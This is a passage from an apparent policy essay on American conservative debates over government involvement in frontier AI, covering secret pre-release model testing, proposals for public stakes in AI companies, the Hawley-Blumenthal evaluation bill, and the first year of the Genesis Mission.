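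He doesn't expect this, because the state and the companies need each other. He would also like every bank, university and major industry to depend on the best models, so that they would lobby against a seizure. That could work, but it assumes that officials can see their own long-term interests. In the same interview, he complained that the administration had confirmed other countries' fears about relying on American AI by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models with about 90 minutes' notice.

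### Secret testing and a government monopoly

Ball's most immediate worry in June 2026 was a voluntary program, created by an executive order on cybersecurity, in which the government tests new models 30 days before their release. The program involves no government ownership. Its details are mostly classified, and Ball expected the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and has expertise in hacking, to do most of the work.

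Ball fears that this could lead to a monopoly in small steps. Companies would first show their best models to intelligence agencies, which would judge them by secret standards. If officials found a model too dangerous, they would ask the company to withhold it or offer it only to approved customers, but the agencies could keep using it. After a few rounds, the public, including most of the people who might object, would no longer know what the most capable models can do. Ball said he would worry about this whoever was president.

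He thinks secrecy also leads to worse decisions. He describes a society as an information-processing system, in which millions of people simultaneously work out how to handle a new technology. A classified program replaces them with perhaps 20 officials, most of whom, in his estimate, don't know much about AI. Each week of delay also costs the companies money, because a new model is most profitable in the few months before competitors catch up.

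The order is much milder than the future Ball describes. Companies can decline, and 30 days is short. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing exactly how a model breaks into a system would help attackers. A program could keep those details classified and still publish its standards, the number of models it tested and any requests to delay a release, which would answer much of his objection without giving up the testing.

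### Is private control safer?

A company that controlled AGI could be dangerous as well. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a lab with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, about Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on military use, argues that nobody elected Amodei and the public can't remove him, whereas the Pentagon answers to an elected president.

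Some conservatives have started to ask the same question about private power in general. The Federalist Society holds that "the state exists to preserve freedom", but American Compass, a think tank that favors a more active state, points out that this principle doesn't specify which threats to freedom the state must guard against. A state that guards only against its own power could leave people at the mercy of a company. Aschenbrenner goes further, making a Burkean argument for trusting America's old institutions over any company's board.

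In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Ball concedes that private companies probably shouldn't use contracts to set military policy, and he thinks Congress should write such limits into law. But he warns against equating "democratic" control with government control. He argues that the gap between them has grown because Congress rarely passes laws and presidents of both parties stretch their powers. In the Hoover interview, he called the courts the one functioning branch and noted that they depend on the executive to enforce their rulings. He said he might trust the government with AI more if this were 1923 and Calvin Coolidge were president.

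So Ball and Aschenbrenner both want institutions that have proved they can restrain power. They disagree about whether the American government still has them.

Ball's other reason for preferring private power is that companies have no monopoly on legitimate violence, so they can't arrest people or send soldiers. This is a very good reason today, but it gets weaker as AI approaches superintelligence, so people who expect superintelligence soon can't rely on it for long. A lab that could disable power grids or design new weapons would have a kind of force of its own, and laws against using it would help only if someone could still enforce them.

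Other checks on the companies would weaken for the same reason. Ball says that a chief executive has to keep top researchers happy, and can credibly tell the government that they would rebel if it demanded too much. Once AI does most of the research, neither the chief executive nor the government will need to care as much what the researchers think. Competition may last longer, and it protects customers as long as several companies have models of similar quality, but a company whose AI improved itself quickly could leave the others behind. Elections, courts and generals who disobey orders have a longer record as checks on the government, though advanced AI could also weaken the check from generals.

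Most of the abuses in this debate involved a mix of public and private control. In the cases of the U.S. Steel share and the threats to broadcasters, officials used private companies to get something they couldn't easily order directly. A close partnership between the government and a few AI companies could be the worst arrangement for liberty, because the companies would stop resisting the government and it would stop policing them. Thierer, Sacks and Ball all fear something like this. That danger is a good argument against government shares, but it also counts against the contracts, secret tests and special access that the government can arrange without owning shares.

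### How expecting AGI changes the argument

Among these critics, Ball expects the most from AI and also accepts the most intervention. The table compares their positions in 2025 and 2026.

| Critic | Rules for AI companies | Priority for government in an emergency | Shares for the government | Shares for households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | General laws and taxes | Not discussed | Opposes | Opposes government wealth-sharing deals |
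| Cato's analysts | Existing law first, voluntary safety frameworks | Not discussed | Oppose | Prefer wider private ownership |
| Sacks, June 2026 post | Warns against deeper government involvement | Not discussed | Opposes | Not discussed |
| Ball | Oversight of large developers, with private auditors | Accepts, at market prices | Opposes | Open to it |

Ball is willing to consider dividing perhaps 15% or 20% of the AI companies among American households, but he opposes any shares that officials could vote. Unlike the free-market writers, he also objects to Sanders's version on safety grounds. If dividends from AI companies paid for a popular social program, he argues, the government would find it very hard to restrict those companies, even if their models became too dangerous to sell. He is interested in one safety measure that would reduce enforcement, a public promise from antitrust officials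 not to prosecute AI companies for a narrow agreement to slow down.

Ball's example alone can't show how expecting AGI affects conservatives in general. Samuel Hammond, his former colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, also took very powerful AI seriously, but the compulsory joint venture Hammond proposed in 2023 goes much further than anything Ball proposes, as does Aschenbrenner's national project. All three accept more intervention than Thierer does, which makes sense because general laws look inadequate if machines will soon do most of the thinking. How much more they accept seems to depend on how much they trust the government.

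A financial crisis could test Ball's position before AGI does. He thinks the AI companies' finances are so entangled with those of chipmakers, energy companies and investors that the effects of a fall in spending could spread quickly, and that the government might reasonably step in. He doesn't want the companies to ask for a government guarantee, but he thinks they already have an implicit one. He didn't say whether the government should take shares in return, as it did when it rescued General Motors.

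## Populists, Trump and public stakes in AI companies

When Trump began talking in June 2026 about public stakes in AI companies, he said they would make Americans richer and less alarmed by AI. The commission and Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted a national effort because AI could change the balance of military power. The case for public stakes rests on AI's potential effects on jobs and wealth at home, so it can appeal even to people who want AI development to slow down.

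### Jobs, executives and a claim on the wealth

By then many of Trump's voters had turned against the AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Steve Bannon used his podcast, *War Room*, to attack them for stealing copyrighted work, destroying jobs and leaving enormous power with a few unelected technologists. Republican strategists could see the unease in their polls. Republican lawmakers had tried several times to restrict the industry over job losses and children's safety, but the White House had rejected each attempt. Trump wanted fast AI development, but he also wanted the support of people who feared it. Public stakes would let him offer those voters something without slowing the companies down.

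A separate argument is that the public is entitled to a share of the wealth from AI. Roytburg (2026) describes the original bargain behind the AI boom, in which private investors take the risk, private companies own the first gains, and the public can buy in later through the stock market. Critics on the left and the right reply that the public has already contributed. According to *Here's comes the AI bailout* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wants Americans to share in wealth that the companies built by taking other people's writing, art and recordings. Bannon makes the same complaint about copyright. Some conservatives also point to what towns near data centers give up, such as farmland and reliable electricity.

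These grievances call for different remedies. If AI companies took writers' work without paying, they owe those writers money, which supports damages or license fees better than a fund that pays everyone equally. Towns that lose farmland could ask for compensation or refuse permits. Job losses are the best reason for a general fund, because nobody knows in advance whose job AI will replace.

### What Bannon and Hawley have asked for

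Bannon and Hawley have mostly asked for limits on AI companies rather than shares in them. Bannon did call for outright public ownership in June 2025, when he urged Trump to seize Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, under the Defense Production Act. Trump and Musk were feuding at the time, and Bannon was trying to punish Musk rather than set up a fund for the public. That October he signed a statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, that called for nearly the opposite of a Manhattan Project for AGI, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

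Josh Hawley has worked mainly through legislation. In September 2025 he backed a bill to let people sue AI companies over harm from their products. The same week, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill on testing the most advanced models. In his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley accuses large technology companies of letting the risks of AI grow "unchecked and underreported". The testing bill's text only partly supports its reputation as a nationalization bill.

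U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) mentions nationalization once. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy with eight tasks. The last is to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", that could prevent or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". The bill wouldn't nationalize any company or authorize the president to do so. Congress would have to pass another law to carry out the department's proposals.

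Officials might have to write those proposals sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The bill defines it as AI that can match or exceed people across most domains, work independently for long periods, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The first condition is close to what many researchers call AGI. A system would also count if someone could easily modify it to meet all three.

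The bill's other provisions would affect companies much sooner. Anyone who develops a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to join the program and, on request, give the department the model's code, training data and weights. A company that refused couldn't release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company that cooperated could release its model even if the model did badly in the tests. The bill has no approval step, though Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described it as requiring the department's approval.

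Hawley's concern for workers also shows in the bill's list of "adverse AI incidents", which includes serious damage to healthy labor markets alongside loss of control over an AI system and attacks on critical infrastructure. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Biometric Update calls the nationalization clause perhaps the bill's most controversial, and reports the senators' answer that planning for extreme scenarios is one of the bill's strengths. A plan would help officials make better decisions without committing them to nationalization, but it would also make nationalization easier for a future president to propose in a crisis. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since. Ted Cruz, who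 chairs that committee, generally opposes AI regulation. The bill will expire with this Congress in early January 2027.

### The stake proposals of 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI first pitched a public wealth fund to the administration in 2025, according to Quartz, before Sanders or Trump took up the idea. Under his proposal, AI companies would donate shares to the federal government, which would put them in the fund and pay the returns directly to citizens.

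Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in early June 2026. He wanted the public to own 50% of the leading AI companies and the government to have a say in how they operate.

On June 5, in answer to reporters on Air Force One, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the companies he named. He also suggested giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public, of whom he said, "You make them a partnership in this revolution."

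On June 10 he repeated the idea in the Oval Office. He said he would soon meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss how their companies could give something back, and promised that "the public will become very rich", according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

Commentators disagreed about why Trump was interested. Lichtenberg thought he was accepting the populist argument that Sanders had just made. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed it to a dealmaker's desire for profit. The profit explanation fits his record better, since he had already taken stakes in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, which few people blamed for mass job losses. In May, for example, the administration had committed $2 billion for stakes in nine quantum companies, according to Enki AI's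 *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*.

On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) linked the talks to scrutiny in Washington over misuse of advanced models and whether ordinary Americans would gain from the industry's enormous valuations.

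Altman wanted every leading AI company to give up 5% of its shares, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. This would protect OpenAI, because a company that gave away shares alone would become less attractive to investors than its rivals, but the other companies would have to agree. Anthropic and the White House hadn't discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). At the end of October, Mark (2026) wrote in *THE BIG AI COMPANIES ARE SETTING THE STAGE* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now also wanted the public and the government to have a "stake". The post is hostile and appeared on an investment blog, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic had made an offer.

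On November 24 Trump told the New York Post that he had considered taking a government stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier AI companies use. He said it was "probably not too late", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*. On December 1 senior White House officials told Semafor that people should take his interest seriously. He hadn't yet raised the idea with Nvidia, and nobody had announced a size or a price. OpenAI and the government hadn't announced a deal either.

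Because Nvidia isn't an AI lab, a share of its profits would have even less to do with running AI research than a share of OpenAI's. The government already takes 25% of the revenue from some of Nvidia's chip sales to China without owning any of the company, according to Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths*. But a stake in Nvidia would fit a policy of government ownership that had grown quickly. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* counted 41 companies on December 1, roughly double Cato's count from June.

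### What 5% would be worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Five percent of that is:

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

The stake would be worth about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. Most of that couldn't be spent right away, because a fund that sold all its shares would have nothing left to pay out later. If the fund paid out 4% of its value every year, each American would get $5 a year. Sanders's 50% stake would be worth ten times as much, about $1,250 a person, or $50 a year at the same rate.

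Altman's plan to include every leading company would raise these numbers, but they would still be modest. For a 5% stake to be worth $1,000 a person, the companies would have to be worth $6.8 trillion together, or eight times OpenAI's value in March. Supporters can reasonably answer that AI companies may become worth far more than that, especially if they automate a large share of all work, which is also when people would most need the money. Even then, other shareholders would keep 95% of the gains.

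So a 5% stake only partly satisfies the claim on the wealth, and it would do very little for someone who lost a job to AI. It might even worsen the third grievance, because people who distrust AI executives would see them become the government's business partners.

### What the shares would control

Even shareholders with votes influence research only indirectly. They elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive decides which models to train. They may also vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter. Non-voting shares entitle their owner to dividends and the proceeds of a sale, but give no say in these decisions.

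With 5% of the votes, the government could rarely change a result unless the other shareholders were closely divided. At OpenAI it might not be able to elect even one director, because the company's October 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit foundation the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The early reports of OpenAI's offer don't say whether the government's shares would carry votes, though voting rights might matter less there than at an ordinary company.

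The Intel deal of August 2025 shows that a larger stake can come with little formal control. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no special right to information. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions, though it has an option to buy more shares.

| Arrangement | Claim on profits | Votes | Influence over research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, non-voting | 5% | None | None |
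| 5%, voting | 5% | Rarely decisive | Very little, through directors |
| Intel stake, 2025 | 9.9% | Must mostly follow the board | None directly |
| 50%, voting | 50% | Can block any vote and would win most | Large, through directors |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | None | None | None directly, but officials can demand a model's weights |

The bill would let officials obtain a copy of a frontier model to test without the government owning any of the company. None of the four kinds of stake automatically includes this power. It is much more useful than a dividend if officials are worried about what a model can do.

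The government can also put pressure on a company in ways that don't depend on formal rights. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes papers prepared for Intel's board that became public through a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also include advice to the board that "rejection will have consequences" and that it should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. Intel has kept the full meeting notes sealed, so the papers show the advice the board received but not everything its members said.

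The government had this power over Intel before it owned any shares, because it controlled the grants and could help or hurt Intel with customers. The passive stake was more a result of that power than a source of it. Primack thinks Trump now has a different kind of hold over Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, recently got his job back with Trump's support. Congress could make a deal with Nvidia harder, since members of both parties are frustrated with Huang and the White House.

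### Bailouts and power in Washington

Part of the populist right opposes public stakes because it distrusts the AI companies, the same reason others support them. Daniel Horowitz, a conservative podcast host, argued in a June column for Blaze Media (2026) that OpenAI wanted the public as a shareholder so the government could never let it fail. In his view, once the public owned part of the industry, politicians could defend every subsidy, loan guarantee and bailout as protection for the public's investment.

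Horowitz cites OpenAI's earlier requests for government help as evidence. In November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would need a federal "backstop" for its spending. She later denied that it wanted a bailout. Horowitz also cites a letter in which OpenAI asked the White House science office for grants, loans and loan guarantees for the AI industry, partly to compete with China. He thinks the proposed "stake" is the same "backstop" under another name.

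By the end of November he was warning of a bailout as early as 2027. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) compares the danger to the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009, which helped start the Tea Party movement. That history matters to Republicans because many of their current politicians entered politics through the Tea Party.

Kyrylenko (2026) made a broader objection in November in The New American, a magazine tied to the anti-communist John Birch Society. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* argues that public stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington and that markets should make these decisions. Thierer and Sacks had made versions of this argument in June. The warnings about bailouts and concentrated power are connected, because a bailout is the most likely way for a small stake to become a large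 one. The rescue of General Motors left the government owning most of the company.

Defenders of public stakes have answers to some of these objections. Altman argues that giving the public a financial stake is the best way to share AI's gains. Under his original plan, the returns would go straight to citizens, so officials couldn't spend them on favored projects. Trump regularly points to the rise in Intel's share price since the government took its stake. The rise shows that the government bought at a good time, but not that public ownership helped Intel or that a stake in an AI company would do as well.

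The donated shares would also carry less legal risk than Horowitz implies when he warns that Americans would own the industry's losses. Shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts, so if OpenAI went bankrupt, the public's shares could become worthless but taxpayers would owe nothing. The danger he describes is political, and it depends on how much people come to rely on the fund. It would exist even if he were wrong that the AI industry can never make money, which is the weakest part of his column. Few voters would demand a bailout to save $5 a year, but they might if the payments had become a large part of their income. The version of the plan that would help people most would therefore also create the strongest pressure for a rescue.

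Mike Masnick, who isn't on the right, asked in his July column for Techdirt how the money would reach the public and what would happen to it if the AI market fell. He also accused the technology investors who had attacked President Biden's mild AI rules of keeping quiet about Trump's plan, which was true of some of them but not of Sacks.

### From a share in profits to a national program

A 5% government stake in OpenAI would not by itself start a Manhattan Project for AGI. If OpenAI donated new shares, it would issue one for every 19 existing shares, and its other shareholders would bear the cost. The company would get no new money for chips or researchers. The government would own a claim on the results of OpenAI's work, but OpenAI could still decide what to build without the government's involvement.

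A public stake in AI companies could still lead to a government AGI program. A public fund might use its returns to buy more shares from the companies, which would help pay for larger data centers. If private investors pulled back, the government could become the main funder of frontier AI and could then ask for a say in research. It could gain that influence faster by rescuing a company, or Congress could give the public's shares more votes than other shares, much as France did with its shares in Renault.

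In any deal, who votes the shares and whether the government puts in new money would therefore be better evidence of the government's plans than the percentage it holds. A donated, non-voting stake would be a small tax on AI investors, paid in shares. If the government instead bought a stake with board seats, providing tens of billions of dollars in new funding, the deal would be much closer to what the commission asked for in 2024.

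## The Genesis Mission as a narrower program

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14363, six months before he began talking about public stakes in AI companies. His administration compares the program to the Manhattan Project. The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of applying AI to science, but it doesn't call for building AGI.

### What Trump ordered

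The founding text, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens in terms the commission might have used. Trump describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The section that creates the program defines it more modestly, as an effort to speed up the *application* of AI to scientific discovery. Trump also promises faster AI development in one sentence, but he never mentions AGI, superintelligence or China, and none of his instructions is about building a more powerful general-purpose model.

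The comparison with the atomic bomb wasn't essential to the plan. *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, a White House press release from the same day, compared the plan to the Apollo program instead.

Much of the plan is also older than the debate about a race to AGI. insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum 'Genesis Mission' Research Platform* (2025) traces it to a strategy for linking the government's scientific supercomputers into a national network. The Department of Energy proposed that strategy in 2020, at the end of Trump's first term, and the Biden administration continued it. Five years of support from both parties would be unusual for a crash program against a rival.

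### The American Science and Security Platform

Most of the order is about a shared research system called the American Science and Security Platform, which the Department of Energy must build and run. Its main parts are:

- **Computers.** The national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services, with enough power to train large models as well as run them.
- **Data.** The government's scientific datasets, which Trump calls the largest such collection in the world, along with open data, companies' data and synthetic data that the department's computers generate.
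- **Scientific foundation models.** A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. These would each cover one area of science, such as biology or materials.
- **AI agents.** Programs that carry out several steps of work on their own, such as searching through possible designs, judging the results of experiments and running routine parts of a project.
- **Automated laboratories.** Robots that do experiments, and in some cases make products, under the direction of an AI system.

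Joining these parts is meant to let each one feed the next. Suppose researchers want a better battery material. A model trained on past experiments suggests thousands of compounds, and simulations on a supercomputer rule out most of them. An agent picks the few dozen that would be most informative to test, robots make and test them, and the results are added to the model's training data. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory already has a prototype of the robotic part, called the A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials.

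In *Science*, a report to the president on research policy, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios (2026) estimates that a new material takes about 20 years to get from the laboratory into use, and that loops like this could make the process ten times faster. The tenfold estimate looks optimistic, because robots speed up only the experiments. The report also lists slow physical processes and slow institutions among the limits on what AI can do for science, and both would still delay a new battery after the experiments were finished.

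### Who runs it and on what terms

Wright, the energy secretary, sets priorities within his department and operates the platform. Kratsios has "general leadership" of the whole effort and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, an under secretary of energy who used to lead IBM's research division, runs the effort day to day. None of the three has the power Groves had during the war. They can reorganize the Department of Energy's own work, but they have to persuade other agencies and companies to join.

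The order offers companies several kinds of partnership, most of which the laboratories already used. In a cooperative research and development agreement, for example, a federal laboratory and a company work on a project together. The laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but no money, and the company can get an exclusive license to what the laboratory's employees invent. Trump also wants common security rules, strict vetting of outside users, and standard agreements for sharing data and models.

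The order leaves ownership of the results to Wright, who must write policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use. These must cover inventions from AI-directed experiments, which will be difficult because American courts have held that only a person can be an inventor. A company that lets an AI agent do all the inventive work might have nothing to patent. Whatever Wright decides, the order gives the government no claim on a model that a company built for itself, and no way to make a company take part.

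The order's most important limit is financial. Trump attaches the phrase "subject to available appropriations" to six instructions, including the one to demonstrate the platform, and a general clause near the end applies the same limit to everything else. Executive orders usually contain such a clause. Trump could therefore start the Genesis Mission at once by rearranging existing programs, but he needed Congress to fund a large effort.

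| | Commission's recommendation, 2024 | Genesis Mission order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Race to AGI and acquire it | Use AI to speed up scientific discovery |
| Funding | New money and multiyear contracting authority from Congress, no amount given | Whatever Congress provides, no amount given |
| Lead agency | Not named | Department of Energy, with the president's science adviser coordinating |
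| Role of companies | Government contractors | Voluntary research partners |
| Priority powers | DX rating for AI-related items | None |
| Ownership | Not stated | Energy secretary writes the rules for results, and companies keep their own models |

### Did the department meet its deadlines?

Trump gave Wright six deadlines in the first year, and three of them are useful tests of progress.

Wright had 60 days, until January 23, 2026, to send Kratsios a list of at least 20 scientific and technological problems of national importance that AI might help to solve. The first list had 26, well above the minimum, and it later grew to 33, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a fact sheet for the program's first anniversary. The list went to the White House before it was made public, so its publication date doesn't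 show whether Wright met the deadline, but by March the department was inviting proposals on 21 of the problems.

The next deadline was harder to meet. Wright had until August 21, 2026, 270 days after the order, to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one of the challenges. In February Gil told FedScoop that the department would show a minimum viable product, the simplest usable version, later in the year. The department later unveiled the platform, and *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) counts it among the first year's achievements.

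It is still unclear whether the department met the August deadline, because unveiling a platform is easier than showing that it works on a real problem. The mission's first new supercomputer, Lux, was under construction in July, and StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported that funded projects would start using it in October. The department could have used its older supercomputers for a demonstration in the meantime.

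Wright's first annual report to the president was due on November 24, 2026. It has to cover the platform's status, the partnerships with companies, and any scientific advances, publications and prototypes. The order doesn't require him to publish it. The department's fact sheet, released the day the report was due, covers some of the same subjects, but it is publicity rather than the evaluation Trump ordered.

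### Money

The first awards came within three weeks of the order. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announces more than $320 million, drawn from the July 2025 tax law and existing department funds. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reports that most of it went to projects at the national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne.

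In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million to researchers. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and in July it selected nearly 300 projects. In October it gave 12 more ambitious projects a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a detailed simulation of its experimental fusion machine. Another, led by the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models. A third, led by Fermilab, will use AI to design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold.

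Two larger numbers need more care. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, as Smith (2026), in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, reported. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. (In October the White House announced $2.4 billion for the consortium of companies and other partners, according to Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*. That is probably an earlier count of the same contributions, so readers shouldn't add the two.)

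The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request, Wilkinson reports. The Senate Appropriations Committee then proposed a ceiling of $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, about 39% of the White House request. Lawmakers hadn't agreed on a final amount by late November, and the department was running at the previous year's funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on December 11.

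The Manhattan-sized AI program that Berg and Ho described would cost about $122 billion a year, roughly 260 times the Senate committee's figure. Even if the agencies and companies spent their whole $7.5 billion in a single year, that would be about a sixteenth of the $122 billion. Gil told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having", and he has asked Congress to treat it as a roughly ten-year project. He also wants a law making the program permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Without one, the next president could end the mission without going through Congress.

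### Results after a year

After a year, the program has 297 research projects at 369 institutions. The department counts 20 participating federal agencies, and the consortium has grown from about 40 organizations in July to about 70. Lux, a supercomputer the department built with the chipmaker AMD, came online at Oak Ridge in less than a year. In November it entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. A larger machine, Discovery, should follow in 2028, and the department is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two others.

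These results are typical of a well-run funding program in its first year. They consist of awards, partners and equipment, and don't yet include a discovery that clearly depended on the platform. The fact sheet's examples are mostly promises. GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is supposed to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in a day, and a project led by Idaho National Laboratory is supposed to speed up the design and licensing of nuclear plants. Most of the projects were only a few months old at the anniversary, so it would be unfair to expect more.

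The mission's official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, but success may be hard to test even later. Kratsios argues in his report that counting papers is a poor way to measure science, and that AI will make it trivial to produce more of them. He warns that each researcher could appear more productive while science as a whole got no better, and he wants AI systems that check results to grow as fast as those that produce them. His worry is sensible, and it leaves the administration without an agreed measure of research productivity and impact.

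A change of vocabulary has made the program look more ambitious than it is. In its October announcement, the department says its awards will unleash discoveries with "Super Intelligence", and in the fact sheet it calls Lux a "SI supercomputer". The department was following Trump's September 29, 2026 order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in agency documents, and had not started building superintelligence in the ordinary sense. The order left the legal definitions alone (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Federal documents now contain many references to superintelligence, but nearly all are about ordinary AI.

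### The White House's reason for staying narrow

Kratsios's report of July 2026 gives the clearest account of why the administration chose this program over a larger one. He notes that American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, more than the combined inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. He argues that when AI research is "flush with capital", the government adds little by funding AI in general and can add more by applying AI to problems whose solutions would open up whole fields, as sequencing the human genome did.

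He thinks today's AI suits problems with a huge number of possible answers, plenty of well-organized data, and a clear way to score each attempt. Predicting protein shapes met all three conditions. Scientists had decades of measured structures to train on and a regular competition to test their predictions. Many other fields lack the data, and the government owns much of what exists, from weather records to genetic sequences. It also has 17 national laboratories, with about 40,000 staff and $20 billion a year in funding. A company could pay for a bigger cluster of chips than the Department of Energy, but it couldn't easily buy a particle accelerator or fifty years of weather data.

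Kratsios concludes that public institutions must learn to "leverage rather than replicate" what private companies can do. This comes close to rejecting the 2024 recommendation, although he is writing about science and doesn't discuss the recommendation. His conclusion also fits Wright's view that AI companies mainly need electricity.

### Reactions on the right

The Genesis Mission gave most conservatives little reason to object. It takes no shares in companies, compels no company, and creates no regulator. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a short memo for Republican members, summarizes the executive order behind the program without praising or criticizing it. As background, it lists Trump's AI Action Plan and his order removing Biden's AI rules. A Republican office could therefore present the new federal program as part of a deregulatory agenda.

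A columnist at the conservative site RedState (2026) was enthusiastic about the program. The columnist's only concern was that a future Democratic administration might turn it into a jobs scheme for its own supporters. This concern depends on who runs the program, whereas Ball's worry about secret testing applies under any president. It is weaker in principle but probably more common among Republican voters, and it gives them a reason to be cautious about the permanent law that Gil wants.

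The program also fits what writers at the Foundation for American Innovation had been saying. In the order, Trump cites the AI Action Plan, which Ball helped write before joining the foundation, as recognizing the need to invest in AI for science. The program avoids the secret federal site that Hammond had warned against, but it is much smaller than the joint venture he proposed in 2023 and does little of the safety research he had wanted publicly funded.

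Free-market arguments against industrial policy apply only partly to the program. A research grant usually gives the government no lasting interest in one company's success, so it isn't what Lincicome calls state corporatism. Thierer's case for leaving choices to competing firms applies more strongly, because the government is choosing problems and, in some cases, suppliers. In May 2026 the department made Reflection AI, a young company that builds open models, a model provider for the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Still, funding nearly 300 separate projects is much less risky than backing one national champion, since most of them can fail without much damage.

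Republican support for the program was lukewarm when it came to funding. The party controlled both chambers of Congress, and both turned down the $1.2 billion request. Lawmakers may have objected more to the plan for a separate AI and quantum office than to the work itself, and the Senate committee did offer a substantial sum through existing offices. But if a Republican Congress hesitates to spend $1.2 billion on a program that hardly anyone on the right opposes, it would be very unlikely to provide a hundred times as much for one that divides the party.

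### Is it new money?

Critics outside the right have mostly objected to the administration's cuts elsewhere. Axios reports that they find Trump's research goals hard to reconcile with his cuts to federal science agencies. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, told Tech Policy Press that the Genesis Mission should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for other agencies' work.

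The order gives some support to this complaint, because it directs agencies to align their existing AI programs, data and research with the mission. Agencies can commit only money that Congress has given them, so at least some of the $5 billion must be money they would have spent on other research, which would lose that funding, or on the same research under another name. Relabeling research would be harmless, but it would mean the mission is smaller than it sounds.

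Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has denied that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil says he is pressing Congress for more money, and the budget request gives his account some limited support. Kratsios offers a broader defense, arguing that decades of growth in funding, researchers and publications have failed to speed up discovery, and that better tools and institutions would get more from the roughly $200 billion the government spends on research and development each year. He may be right about the last few decades, but his argument doesn't answer the complaint about lost research funding, because a biologist who has lost a grant can't use a better platform to do the work the grant would have paid for.

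### A customer of private companies

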